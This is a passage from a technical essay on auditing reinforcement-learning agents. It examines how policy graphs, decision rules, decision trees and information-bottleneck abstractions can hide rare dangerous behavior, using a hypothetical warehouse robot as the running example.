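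All of this assumes that "failure" covers the harm. In CAPS, failure means not completing the task. For tasks without a goal, Liu and colleagues count an episode as a failure if it runs beyond a set length. A robot that hits someone and then delivers its goods would not count as a failure under the first definition, or under the second if it finished within the set length.

### Which nodes count as critical

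CAPS outlines in red the nodes it considers critical, where it matters which action the agent takes. It calculates the policy's entropy in each state, averages it over each group of states, and marks the 10% of groups with the lowest average. Liu and colleagues describe the 10% as arbitrary. The policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions within a state, whereas the entropy in the objective measures how much the chosen action differs between states.

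CAPS tends to mark nodes where the policy has low entropy, on the reasoning that a well-trained agent should be confident where only one action will work. This succeeds in Mountain Car, where CAPS marks the moment when the car is high on the left slope and stops accelerating, ready to roll down and up the other side. But an agent can also be confident where nothing is at stake, such as on a long empty aisle. And a robot that is split between braking and accelerating in front of a person has high entropy, so CAPS would be unlikely to mark that node, even though the robot might hit someone half the time.

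Version A's behavior would score well on this measure if it had its own node, because a robot that always accelerates at people has zero entropy. In version B, the robot drives forward with about the same certainty whether or not a person is present, so the measure doesn't distinguish the two situations. For agents that always choose the same action in a given state, CAPS instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, and has the same weakness in version B.

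The choice of critical nodes also limits what CAPS tests. To answer "what if" questions, CAPS forces the agent to take a different action at a critical node and records how long the episode lasts and how likely the agent is to fail. It doesn't run this test at dangerous nodes that it hasn't marked as critical.

### What people understood from the graphs

The Mountain Car test was the first of two user studies. Liu and colleagues recruited 163 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each one of three scenes from an episode, with the car on the left slope, on the right slope or at the bottom. The workers then picked the matching node and predicted the next action. Besides Topin and Veloso's graphs, the study included an earlier type by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, with pictures illustrating the nodes.

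| Graph | Workers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Workers without a graph scored well below the one in three expected from guessing among three actions. They probably assumed that the car should simply drive towards the flag, which doesn't work. A CAPS graph corrected this for most people, and the difference is far too big to be chance. But only the CAPS graphs had descriptions in words, so the study can't separate the benefit of the words from that of how CAPS groups states.

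The paper's abstract gives different figures, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, as does the abstract by McCalmon and colleagues. These figures seem to come from the table in McCalmon and colleagues' paper, where 80% of the 20 workers who took longest with CAPS graphs got both answers right, compared with 10% of the 20 who took longest with Zahavy's graphs. Neither abstract mentions this restriction. The results for all workers, 70% and 16%, are the ones to use.

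Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the CAPS graph and report that the size chosen by the objective gave the best combination of comprehension and low action entropy. Once workers had found the right node, at least 90% predicted the right action, so the hard part was finding the node. This supports limiting the number of nodes, at least for a task like Mountain Car, where a state is only a position and a speed.

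The CAPS evaluation doesn't show that the chosen graph size is right for an audit. All three scenes came from an ordinary episode, and nobody had to find a hazard or decide whether the agent was safe. If a smaller graph had merged away a rare and dangerous state, its score would not have suffered. Researchers could test graph sizes for auditing by planting such a state and counting how many people find it at each size.

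Graphs may also suit some questions better than others. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated. Their answers were more accurate with a different form of summary than with side-by-side policy graphs, one for each agent.

In a second study, students explored CAPS graphs for Mountain Car and a grid world and could ask up to three "what if" questions. When asked for the agent's failure probability at the start, 98% answered correctly for Mountain Car and 94% for the grid world. People can evidently read the number off the graph, so an auditor who sees 0.1% on a node will probably accept it as accurate.

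Here too the abstract is more favorable than the tables. It reports that 68.2% of users became more confident that they understood the agent. In the tables, confidence rose for 21 of 44 people in Mountain Car (48%) and 15 of 51 in the grid world (29%), and fell for almost a fifth of users in each environment.

### Adding an estimate of risk

Members of the same group later adapted CAPS for safety. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that CAPS can't address how safety violations affect the agent's behavior. xSRL trains two additional estimators, one for future reward and one for the future cost of safety violations, and displays both estimates on each node. The separate cost estimate could help with version B because it can include a collision that the reward leaves out.

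xSRL still averages the risk over the states in a node, so one disastrous state among 1,000 safe ones would barely change the average. Across five agents, the risk shown on the graph differed from the underlying estimates by a normalized error of 33% to 63%. xSRL also lets developers attack the agent by forcing it to take bad actions in dangerous places, to see how it fails. But it picks those places by their average risk, so it would probably miss the node with the one disastrous state.

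Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on 270 people, using an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in risky states, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents under attack without protection, participants were right 60.37% of the time with either CAPS or xSRL. For protected agents, they were right 77.4% of the time with xSRL and 73.7% with CAPS. When asked which of two agents was safer, 84% chose correctly with CAPS and 81% with xSRL, averaged over three kinds of protection.

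These results come closer to an audit than the Mountain Car study does, and they suggest people can recognize an unsafe agent from a graph. But the conditions were favorable, because the attacks made failures frequent and participants had watched videos of the agent failing and succeeding before they answered. Even so, adding average risk to the nodes made little difference.

### Choosing the number of groups by hand

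Penalizing each node still requires an arbitrary choice, the value of α, in place of the number of nodes. In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) choose the number directly. They used 5 groups for Mountain Car and Cart Pole, 10 for two other simulated tasks and 11 for the game Flappy Bird. To choose these numbers, they ran the method several times and inspected the results, looking for the fewest groups that still kept similar states together. They leave a better way of choosing the number, along with user studies, to future work.

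With so few groups, giving a rare danger its own group would mean dropping a more common distinction. The Flappy Bird graph also leaves out arrows with a probability below 2% to make it easier to read. In the example with 1,000 states, the same cutoff would remove the 0.1% arrow for accelerating, which was the best remaining sign of version A.

Unlike CAPS, ASAP groups states by attention, which measures how much each feature affects the agent's choice of action compared with a baseline, usually the starting state. In version B, the robot drives forward whether or not a person is there, so "a person is in the aisle" should get no attention in any group. An auditor who knows that people walk through the warehouse could notice this from a graph with only five nodes.

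But zero attention is hard to interpret if the log contains no people. The feature then never differs from its baseline, and ASAP's bias toward simple explanations pushes the feature's attention to zero even for a robot that always stops for people. To tell the careful robot from the dangerous one, the auditor would have to add states with people in the aisle to the log.

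## Rules and decision trees: what a high accuracy score leaves out

A policy graph shows what an agent does and where it goes next. Rule sets and decision trees predict only the agent's action from features of its current state, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn". They are short and easy to score, since anyone with a log can count how often the predictions are right. But the score is an average over steps, so the steps that matter to an auditor may hardly affect it.

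### Rules for an agent near lava

In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022), McCarthy, Nair and colleagues trained an agent on 5×5 grids adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. If it steps into lava, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. If it reaches the goal, it earns up to 1.9 points, depending on how direct its route was.

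The agent saw the whole grid, but the researchers based their rules on a window of 3 by 2 cells in front of the agent, recording whether each cell held lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. They ran agents from three training runs for 500 episodes each and gave the recorded states and actions to a rule learner. The learner first learned to predict whether the agent turns or moves forward, and then whether a turn is left or right.

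The rule learner comes from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). It joins conditions with "and" to make clauses, and clauses with "or" to make a rule set. Each clause has a complexity of 1 plus the number of conditions in it, so "lava ahead" scores 2 and "wall ahead and nothing on the left" scores 3. The user caps the total complexity, and the learner looks for the rule set within that cap that makes the fewest errors on the log. A false alarm counts once for every clause that triggers it. There are far too many possible clauses to list, so the learner starts with a few and keeps adding ones that would improve the result. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which describes the software toolkit that McCarthy's group used, gives a lighter version that penalizes complexity instead of capping it.

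A lower cap or a higher penalty makes the summary coarser. Every logged step counts the same, so a clause's value depends only on how many errors it removes. If only one step in a log of 10,000 has a person in an aisle, a clause about people can remove at most one error, and any equally short clause that removes two will be chosen over it.

The agents reached the goal in 97.0% of the 1,500 episodes. Four of the six published rules were:

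| Condition | Predicted action | Agent agreed | Agent disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava ahead | Turn | 99% | 1% |
| Wall ahead | Turn | 58% | 42% |
| Wall on the left | Turn right | 88% | 12% |
| Goal on the right | Turn right | 100% | 0% |

### The exceptions to the lava rule

The first stage has only two actions, turning and moving forward, so an agent that doesn't turn when lava is ahead moves into it. Every step in the 1% disagreement is therefore fatal.

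McCarthy and colleagues print the disagreement rate beside each rule and mention that the agent sometimes stepped into lava. An auditor who saw only the rule "turn if lava is ahead" would probably take it as a guarantee. The disagreement rate shows that the agent walks into lava about once in every 100 times that lava is ahead, and the auditor can look up those steps in the log. If the occasions are independent, an agent that faces lava 100 times has a 63% chance of stepping in at least once.

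The column doesn't show how serious a disagreement is. The wall rule has the highest disagreement rate of the six, but walking into a wall only wastes a step. An auditor who checked the rules from highest disagreement rate to lowest would reach the lava rule fifth.

Counting by steps also gives more weight to the milder failure. Some agents got stuck until they ran out of steps, and one such episode can add many bad steps to the log. An agent that walks into lava adds only one, because the episode ends. A few agents stuck facing a wall might account for much of the 42%. The average reward implies that, allowing for rounding, fewer than 30 of the 1,500 episodes can have ended in lava. If every successful episode had earned the full 1.9 points and no agent had touched lava, the average would have been 1.84. The actual average was 1.83, and each 1% of episodes ending in lava lowers it by 0.01.

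The rules also miss a lot of ordinary behavior. The model that predicts turns was right 80% of the time, with an F1 score of 62%. F1 combines the share of predicted turns that happened with the share of actual turns that the model predicted. The agent could see the whole grid, so some of the missed turns may have been towards a goal outside the six-cell window.

McCarthy and colleagues suggest feeding rules back to the agent as constraints. "Turn if lava is ahead" would be a useful constraint because it would block the steps where the agent fails to turn, which are exactly the steps where the rule misdescribes it. But this only works if the agent usually does the right thing. In version B, the warehouse robot always drives forward when a person is in the aisle, so a rule learned from its log would enforce the dangerous behavior.

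### How much fidelity is enough

The lava rule at least includes the hazard. A summary can leave the hazard out and still have near-perfect fidelity, as the two versions of the warehouse robot showed. For version B, even a disagreement column would show nothing wrong.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show that a decision tree can have high fidelity, meaning it correctly predicts most of a neural network's actions, and still guarantee little about the network's safety. They built trees to imitate networks that control a team of drones on a 20×20 grid. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations predicted 78.2% of actions correctly, and adding hand-designed features raised this to 97.9%. Their bound assumes the worst case, in which any disagreement between tree and network could lead to a collision.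 The network's collision probability is then at most the tree's plus the number of steps times the error rate. With 200 steps and an error rate of 2.1%, the second term is 4.2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The tree's own collision probability was 0.3%, so showing with this bound that the network's was below 1% would require a fidelity above 99.9965%.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly and found a collision rate of 0.2%. They also checked where the disagreements occurred, and only 7% were in states where another drone was within two cells. Whether this is reassuring depends on how often drones get that close. These disagreements make up about 0.15% of all steps, so the tree is wrong on fewer than 1% of close-range steps if drones are that close 20% of the time, but on about 15% if they are that close only 1% of the time. A separate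 fidelity score for hazardous states would measure this error rate directly, provided someone can list those states.

Even perfect fidelity can mislead if two features always occur together in the data. Suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever a person enters an aisle, and a third version of the robot stops for the lamp. The rule "Stops when a person is in the aisle" would match every step in the log, but the robot would hit someone the first time the lamp failed.

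*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether this kind of substitution misleads people, using a model for bail decisions instead of a reinforcement learning agent. The model relied on race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to deploy it. Another group saw an explanation that replaced race and gender with acceptable features such as previous time in jail. This explanation had 98.2% fidelity, and 88% of the group trusted the model. Another explanation had slightly higher fidelity, 98.9%, but mentioned race and gender, and only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model. The groups were small, with 41 students divided among four conditions, but the differences are large. Trust depended on which features people saw, which fidelity doesn't measure.

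### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Fidelity also counts every wrong prediction equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) partly addresses this problem by introducing VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network but prioritizes states where a mistake would have serious consequences.

The motivating example is essentially a corridor with a large prize behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left matches the network on every step except the one at the door, so it misses the prize and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right earns nearly as much as the network but almost never matches it. Fidelity, which measures how often a policy matches the network, is therefore much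 higher for the always-left policy, and the gap grows with the length of the corridor.

VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Give each recorded state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the value of following the network minus the value of taking the worst action first.
3. Draw a new training set from the record, picking states in proportion to their weights.
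4. Train an ordinary decision tree on this set to predict the network's actions.
5. Run the tree, record the states it reaches with the action the network would have taken in each, add them to the record and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. Step 5 matters because a tree's mistakes can take it into states the network never visits. An older method, DAGGER, uses the same loop without the weights.

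In Abel's eleven-cell grid, VIPER would sample each visit to the cell beside the −1 about 200 times as often as each visit to the starting corner. In the warehouse, suppose the gap is 1 on an ordinary step and 100 when a person is in the aisle. States with a person would then make up about 1% of the training set instead of 0.01%, so a small tree would be much more likely to include a branch for them. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same kind of gap to choose clips, while VIPER uses it to influence which distinctions the tree makes.

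Theory also supports weighting mistakes by how much value they lose. Bastani and colleagues prove that if you measure the value each action loses relative to the network's policy, the expected losses over an episode add up exactly to the tree's shortfall in reward. VIPER has to set its weights before the tree's mistakes are known, so it uses the worst action instead of the tree's actual mistake. The paper's performance guarantee covers a more general algorithm, and for decision trees the method is a heuristic.

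### Tree size, scores and hidden failures

The weighting made trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees from each method that reached a given score.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For Cartpole, a tree with three nodes got a perfect score. Harder tasks need larger trees. One that controls a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

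Small trees are also easier to check by computer. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in Pong could change before the policy chose a different action. The computation took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAGGER's. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

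A 31-node decision tree for a simplified version of Pong played perfectly in 50 test games, but a verifier found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Fifty games without a loss rule out, with 95% confidence, only failures that occur in more than about 6% of games. Either adding a node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and the verifier then proved that the tree never loses.

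The tree introduced this fault, which the original network did not have. This doesn't defeat VIPER's purpose, which is to replace the network with the tree. But an auditor who uses a tree to judge a network that will stay in service can't assume, without further checks, that a fault or proof found for one applies to the other.

A later study, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), found much rarer failures. The original Cartpole proof covered only the first 10 steps of an episode, while *VESPA* tried to prove 21 Cartpole trees extracted with VIPER safe for 200 steps. None passed, and the researchers found actual starting positions from which 20 of them let the pole fall or the cart leave its track. One tree had a near-perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including a failure,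 and an auditor would need around 25 million episodes for a 95% chance.

In Cartpole, the agent earns a point for every step until it fails, so the reward fully captures the danger. Rare failures remained even though the weights were based on the right information.

### Where the weighting fails

VIPER's weights come from the network's Q-values, so they measure the predicted loss of reward, which may be very different from the harm. If version A chooses the action with the highest Q-value, it accelerates at people because accelerating has the highest Q-value in that state. Suppose the highest and lowest Q-values there differ by only 0.2. The state then gets a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for an ordinary step, so VIPER makes an already rare state five times rarer relative to ordinary steps. The state gets a high weight only if some other action has a much lower Q-value, for example because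 stopping would delay many deliveries.

Better Q-values could fix this for version A, but they wouldn't help with version B. A higher weight only makes a mistake count for more, and in version B a tree that never mentions people makes no mistakes.

The weighting also loses its effect if a disastrous action is available in every state. A robot that can always ram the shelves, for a penalty of 100, has a gap of at least 100 in every state, so a state with a person in the aisle gets little extra weight. Weighting by the gap between the chosen action and the second-best one would avoid this, but that gap could be small in a dangerous state with two safe actions.

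For agents that don't produce Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight then measures how much more probable the most likely action is than the least likely one, so it has the same weakness as the entropy measure in CAPS.

### Pruning by use and sorting by risk

Some recent methods deliberately discard rare behavior to keep summaries short. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules from an agent's behavior and drop any that apply to less than 1% of cases. A rule about people in aisles would be dropped even if it were always correct, because it would apply 100 times less often than that threshold requires.

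The surviving rules are still useful for finding weaknesses in the agent. The method extends each rule to similar situations, such as by turning "don't go north into a wall" into the same rule for the other three directions, and then forces the agent to obey the extended rules. If the agent's score improves, it had not learned the rule in all of those situations. Across eleven game and driving environments, between 5% and 16% of the extended rule sets exposed such a weakness. But the test compares average scores over 100 or 250 episodes, so it would seldom detect a weakness in a very rare state.

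Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify trees by removing the nodes that the agent visits least. Because some of these nodes are crucial for earning reward, they run the tree again after each removal and undo the change if the average reward has fallen too far. This check gives limited protection to a branch that makes a robot stop for people. If the robot earns a reward of about 1 per step and loses 100 for a collision, hitting someone on 1 step in 10,000 lowers its average reward by only about 1%.

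A branch that contains harmful behavior is even more likely to be pruned, because removing it may raise the score. This helps if the tree will replace the network, but in an audit it removes evidence of the behavior. In a few cases, Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees scored higher than the unpruned ones. Even before pruning, their tree for a moon-landing task averaged 233 points, while the network it imitated averaged 149. They suggest that the network was overfitted and the simpler tree generalized better. An auditor who judged the network by that tree would have thought it performed much better than it did.

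A decision tree can also predict how risky a state is, rather than which action the agent will take. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) start from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. For each action in each state, they compute the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A state is "safe" if every action keeps this risk below a chosen threshold, "critical" if only some do, "dangerous" if none do, and "unsafe" if the violation has already happened. The tree then shows which features put a state in each category.

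With this approach, any state with a person in the aisle would be critical for both versions of the robot, regardless of what the reward includes or how rarely the state occurs. The tree describes the environment, so an auditor would still have to compare the robot's action in each critical state with the actions that the analysis allows. That comparison would catch version B, where driving forward is the usual action but not an allowed one. But it requires a model that includes people and a specification that forbids hitting them.

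## Treating the summary as compression: average error against worst error

Users make a policy graph or rule set coarser by allowing fewer nodes, splits or clauses. They can also penalize the information that the summary keeps about the agent's state. A group of states that the agent rarely enters adds little information on average, so keeping it separate increases the penalty only slightly.

*State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea from data compression to state abstraction. In apprenticeship learning, a learner watches an expert and tries to perform as well. The researchers studied how few abstract states the learner needs to act like the expert. An auditor can use the same method by treating the trained agent as the expert.

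### Measuring information and error

The surprise of an event with probability p is −ln p, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A coin landing heads has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance has a surprise of 9.21. Entropy is the average surprise. A very rare event has a large surprise but adds little to the average because it almost never happens.

Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If a summary assigns each state to exactly one group, the mutual information between state and group equals the entropy of the group, H(G). A summary with one group therefore keeps 0 nats of information about the state, and one with two equally common groups keeps 0.69.

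KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures the error from predicting with the wrong probabilities. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the summary predicts it with probability q(a), the divergence is

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / q(a))

This is the average extra surprise for someone who relies on the summary. It is zero if the summary's probabilities match the agent's, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the summary rules out.

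### From counting groups to counting information

Abel and colleagues begin with an objective that adds the number of groups to β times the average value lost by following the summarized policy instead of the expert's. A larger β gives a finer summary. They know of no efficient way to minimize this, so they replace the number of groups with entropy and the lost value with KL divergence:

J = H(G) + β · E[KL(agent's policy in the state ‖ policy of its group)]

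The expectation E averages over states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. A group's policy is the average of the agent's policy over the states in that group, with the same weights. In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab (2016) developed this form of objective for clustering data of any kind.

Replacing value with divergence helps an auditor. Suppose an agent does something harmful that also loses reward. A summary that omits the behavior describes a policy that earns more than the agent's, so it scores higher under the original objective. In the experiments, some summarized policies earned slightly more than the expert, which took random actions 5% of the time. KL divergence penalizes any difference from the agent's behavior, including an improvement.

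Measuring average error instead of worst error weakens the connection to value. In the dissertation, Abel argues that if the average divergence is k, the average loss of value is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value, for any weighting of the states. This is false for some weightings. If all the weight is on a state where two policies agree, the average divergence is zero, but their values can differ because they act differently later. Weighting states by the agent's discounted visits and dividing the limit by 1 − γ gives a valid limit on the value lost from the start. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.001, that raises the limit from about 4.5% of the largest possible value to 450%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

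### What it costs to separate the rare acceleration

For version A of the warehouse robot, a summary with a single group predicts "forward" with probability 0.9999 and "accelerate" with probability 0.0001. Its error is 0.0001 nats in an ordinary state and 9.21 nats in a state with a person. The average is

0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 9.21 = 0.00102 nats

If the person gets a separate group, the prediction error falls to zero in both groups. The entropy of the two groups is the same sum as above, 0.00102 nats. J is 0.00102β with one group and 0.00102 with two, so splitting gives a lower J whenever β is above 1. This holds however rare it is to meet a person, because that probability cancels out.

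The result changes if every group adds the same penalty. With a penalty of 1 per group, the split is worthwhile only if β × 0.00102 is greater than 1, which requires β to be above about 980. CAPS also uses a per-node penalty, although it averages its errors over groups instead of steps.

| Share of steps with a person | Average error if merged (nats) | β needed, charge per nat | The same with 5% random actions | β needed, charge of 1 per group | Error in the person state if merged (nats) |
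|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| 1/100 | 0.056 | 1 | 1.5 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.00102 | 1 | 2.5 | 980 | 9.2 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000015 | 1 | 3.6 | 67,000 | 13.8 |

The threshold of exactly 1 assumes that the robot always takes the same action in a given state, which the expert in the experiments did not. The fourth column is for a robot with four actions that picks one at random 5% of the time. The merged group then already predicts an occasional acceleration, so separating the person removes less error for the same penalty. Rarity now matters slightly. The β needed roughly triples between the top and bottom rows, compared with a rise of about 47,000-fold when the penalty is per group.

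Abel and colleagues also discount later steps when they count visits. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 500 of an episode has less than 1% of the total weight, so a danger that appears only late counts as much rarer than it is. This discounting makes little difference if the penalty is per nat, but it could easily determine the outcome if the penalty is per group.

### Why β works like a switch

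The cancellation that protects rare behavior also makes β a poor control for coarseness. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) studied objectives of this kind where the input fully determines the quantity to predict, as a state determines the action when the agent always acts the same way in it. Their β is the reciprocal of Abel's. In Abel's terms, they show that one group per action is a best summary at every β above 1, and that a single group is the best summary below 1. An auditor whose robot has thirty actions therefore can't get an eight-group summary by adjusting β.

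Kolchinsky and colleagues square the information term so that changing the penalty again changes the amount of compression gradually. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using a closely related objective, and got 10, 6, 3 and 1 groups as they increased the penalty. However, the groups were not very meaningful. One run with three groups put the digit 1 in one group, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

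When the agent's actions don't vary within a state, each nat used to separate actions removes one nat of average error, whichever actions they are. The squared penalty therefore gives no special reason to keep "accelerates" separate from an action like "turns left", which is a problem for an audit. But keeping "accelerates" separate uses only about 0.001 nats, so an auditor could require a separate group for every action known to be dangerous and barely affect the rest of the summary.

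### The algorithm and its experiments

The algorithm, DIBS, starts by assigning states to groups at random and then repeats three steps:

1. For each state, score every group as ln(the group's share of visits) − β · KL(the agent's policy in the state ‖ the group's policy).
2. Move the state to the group with the highest score.
3. Recalculate each group's share of visits and its average policy.

The procedure stops when the results barely change between rounds. Strouse and Schwab call the first part of the score "rich-get-richer" because it favors groups that are already large. They also point out that an empty group stays empty, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

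DIBS finds only a local minimum, meaning a summary that its own steps can't improve, so its result can differ from what the table's arithmetic implies. If the person state joins ordinary driving in an early round, and no other group in use predicts acceleration better, it will stay there even at a very large β. Starting with each state in its own group makes this less likely, and an auditor can run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest J.

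The main test was Four Rooms, an 11×11 grid where an agent crosses from the bottom left corner to the top right for a reward of 1. Moves go sideways by accident 10% of the time. Over 500 runs with β between 0 and 4, policies summarized with a single group had a value about 0.45 lower than the expert's. Two groups were enough to come close to the expert's value, and at β = 1 the summarized policies performed almost identically to the expert.

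The example summaries had four groups at β = 1, five at β = 2 and nine at β = 20. The extra groups are probably leftovers from the search, though Abel and colleagues attribute the growth to weaker pressure to compress. The expert has only four actions. If it favors one action in each cell and spreads its random actions evenly, four groups describe it perfectly, and a fifth adds entropy without reducing the error. An auditor shouldn't read the extra groups as finer detail about behavior.

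A variant called SIBS lets a state belong to several groups with different probabilities. Its policies hardly improved until β reached 1, and then they nearly matched the expert. Abel and colleagues suspect this is because SIBS has a harder search problem. Kolchinsky and colleagues' result suggests the simpler explanation that a single group is the best summary until β is about 1.

The dissertation adds a test of learning, in which an agent using the groups from β = 1 did best after 100 episodes, but an agent with no grouping had overtaken all the others after 1,000. Abel and colleagues also adapted SIBS to the Atari game Breakout, using a neural network that compresses the screen into 25 numbers. At β = 2,048, a reconstruction of the screen from those numbers showed the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks, but at β = 2 the reconstruction was much poorer. The compressed agent never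 matched the expert's score.

An agent can therefore play well, or cross a grid, using a summary that leaves out much of what it sees. The tests don't measure how often DIBS keeps a rare action separate, and the worst outcome in Four Rooms is arriving late.

### Looking at the worst state instead

For version A, the average error of the single group is 0.001 nats, but the error in the state with a person is 9.2. An auditor who looks at the largest error will notice the problem immediately. If the objective used the largest error instead of the average, putting that state in its own group would improve the objective at any β above about 0.0001 with a penalty per nat, or above 0.11 with a penalty of 1 per group. Merging rarer events also produces larger errors, so rarity would make a split more likely under this objective.

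The drawback of the largest error is that it doesn't reflect whether a rare action matters. If the robot sounds its horn on 1 step in 10,000 for no particular reason, merging that state also gives an error of 9.2 nats. Keeping the largest error low would require a separate group for every such quirk. One corrupted log entry could also raise the largest error as much as a real danger. If the robot takes random actions 5% of the time, as in the table, the error for a merged person state never exceeds about 4.1 nats, however rare people are.

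One way to keep the main summary small is to build it using the average error and list separately the states it describes worst. For version A, every logged state with a person would be near the top of that list.

None of this helps with version B, where the single group's average and largest errors are both zero. Separating the person would still require 0.00102 nats without reducing either error, so merging scores better on the objective at every β.

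The remedy is to have the summary predict something other than the action, such as whether a collision follows. The information bottleneck works with any quantity the user chooses. If driving forward always hits the person and the robot has no other collisions, the arithmetic is the same as for version A, and the split improves the objective whenever β is above 1. But someone has to record or simulate the collisions first.

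### Bounds on lost value

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, by Abel and colleagues, gives the same bound on the loss from approximate merging for every state, however rare, rather than a bound on the average loss. If merged states have best-policy Q-values within ε of each other, planning with them gets each Q-value wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), because small errors add up over later steps. Choosing the action that looks best can lose up to twice that amount, and repeating such choices at every later step multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ). This gives the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)².

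With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, or 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions is looser, because it also grows with the number of states. With 1,001 states and the same γ, ε would have to be below about 0.00000005.

The bound also concerns reward, not harm. One of the paper's test environments, Minefield, is a 10×4 grid with five randomly placed mines. Moving up from the top row earns 1, entering a mine earns 0, and any other move earns 0.2. Entering a mine earns only 0.2 less than an ordinary move, well within the paper's tolerance of 0.5, so a state next to a mine can merge with one that isn't. With the paper's γ of 0.95, that tolerance is 20 times too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The policies kept nearly all their value as the number of states fell, but that value doesn't measure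 how often they entered a mine.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a new policy planned from the merged states. It doesn't limit how badly those states describe an already trained agent, which is what an auditor of version A needs to know.

### Where a learned abstraction adds detail

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, use value to decide where an abstraction needs more detail. Their agent learns its policy and its abstract states together. It divides a map into square regions, can split any region into four or merge the four back into one, and must use the same action probabilities everywhere within a region. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty λ for each region.

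A split replaces one region with four, adding three to the total. The algorithm splits a region when the highest Q-value in any of the new regions exceeds the old region's highest Q-value by at least 3(1 − γ)λ. With γ = 0.95, the required gain is 1.5 for λ = 10 and 0.75 for λ = 5.

Detail appeared first near the goal and spread outwards, with finer regions around obstacles and narrow corridors. In one 16×16 maze, the agent with λ = 10 used 34 regions and ignored two narrow shortcuts. With λ = 5, it used 55 regions and took both shortcuts.

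The splitting rule doesn't explicitly penalize rarely visited regions, but the algorithm updates Q-values only for regions the agent visits. If the agent never enters a region, the estimates there stay at their starting values and give no new reason to split it. Guan and colleagues saw a related problem when they moved the goal. Some areas near the old goal kept unnecessary detail because the agent had not tried enough alternative actions there.

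The rule also splits off rare opportunities more readily than rare dangers, because it looks for a part of the region that is better than the whole. Suppose three quarters of a region are worth 50 and the remaining quarter, which receives 1 in 10,000 of the agent's visits, is worth −50. The whole region is then worth about 49.99, so the gain from the best quarter is only 0.01, and the region stays merged unless λ is below about 0.07. If the rare quarter were worth 150 instead, the gain would be about 100 and the algorithm would split the region at once. If the quarter worth −50 received a quarter of the visits, the gain would be 25.

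Guan and colleagues prove a bound on the error in every state, but calculating it requires a full model of the environment. The rule therefore uses estimates from the agent's visits instead, which removes the protection for rare states.

The agent must act the same way throughout a region, so its abstraction can't hide a rare action as a summary of version A can. But the abstraction can create version B. If an occupied aisle and an empty one share an abstract state, the robot must treat them the same way, and it will learn to drive forward in both if the aisle is nearly always empty.

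## Summaries by skills and task sequences

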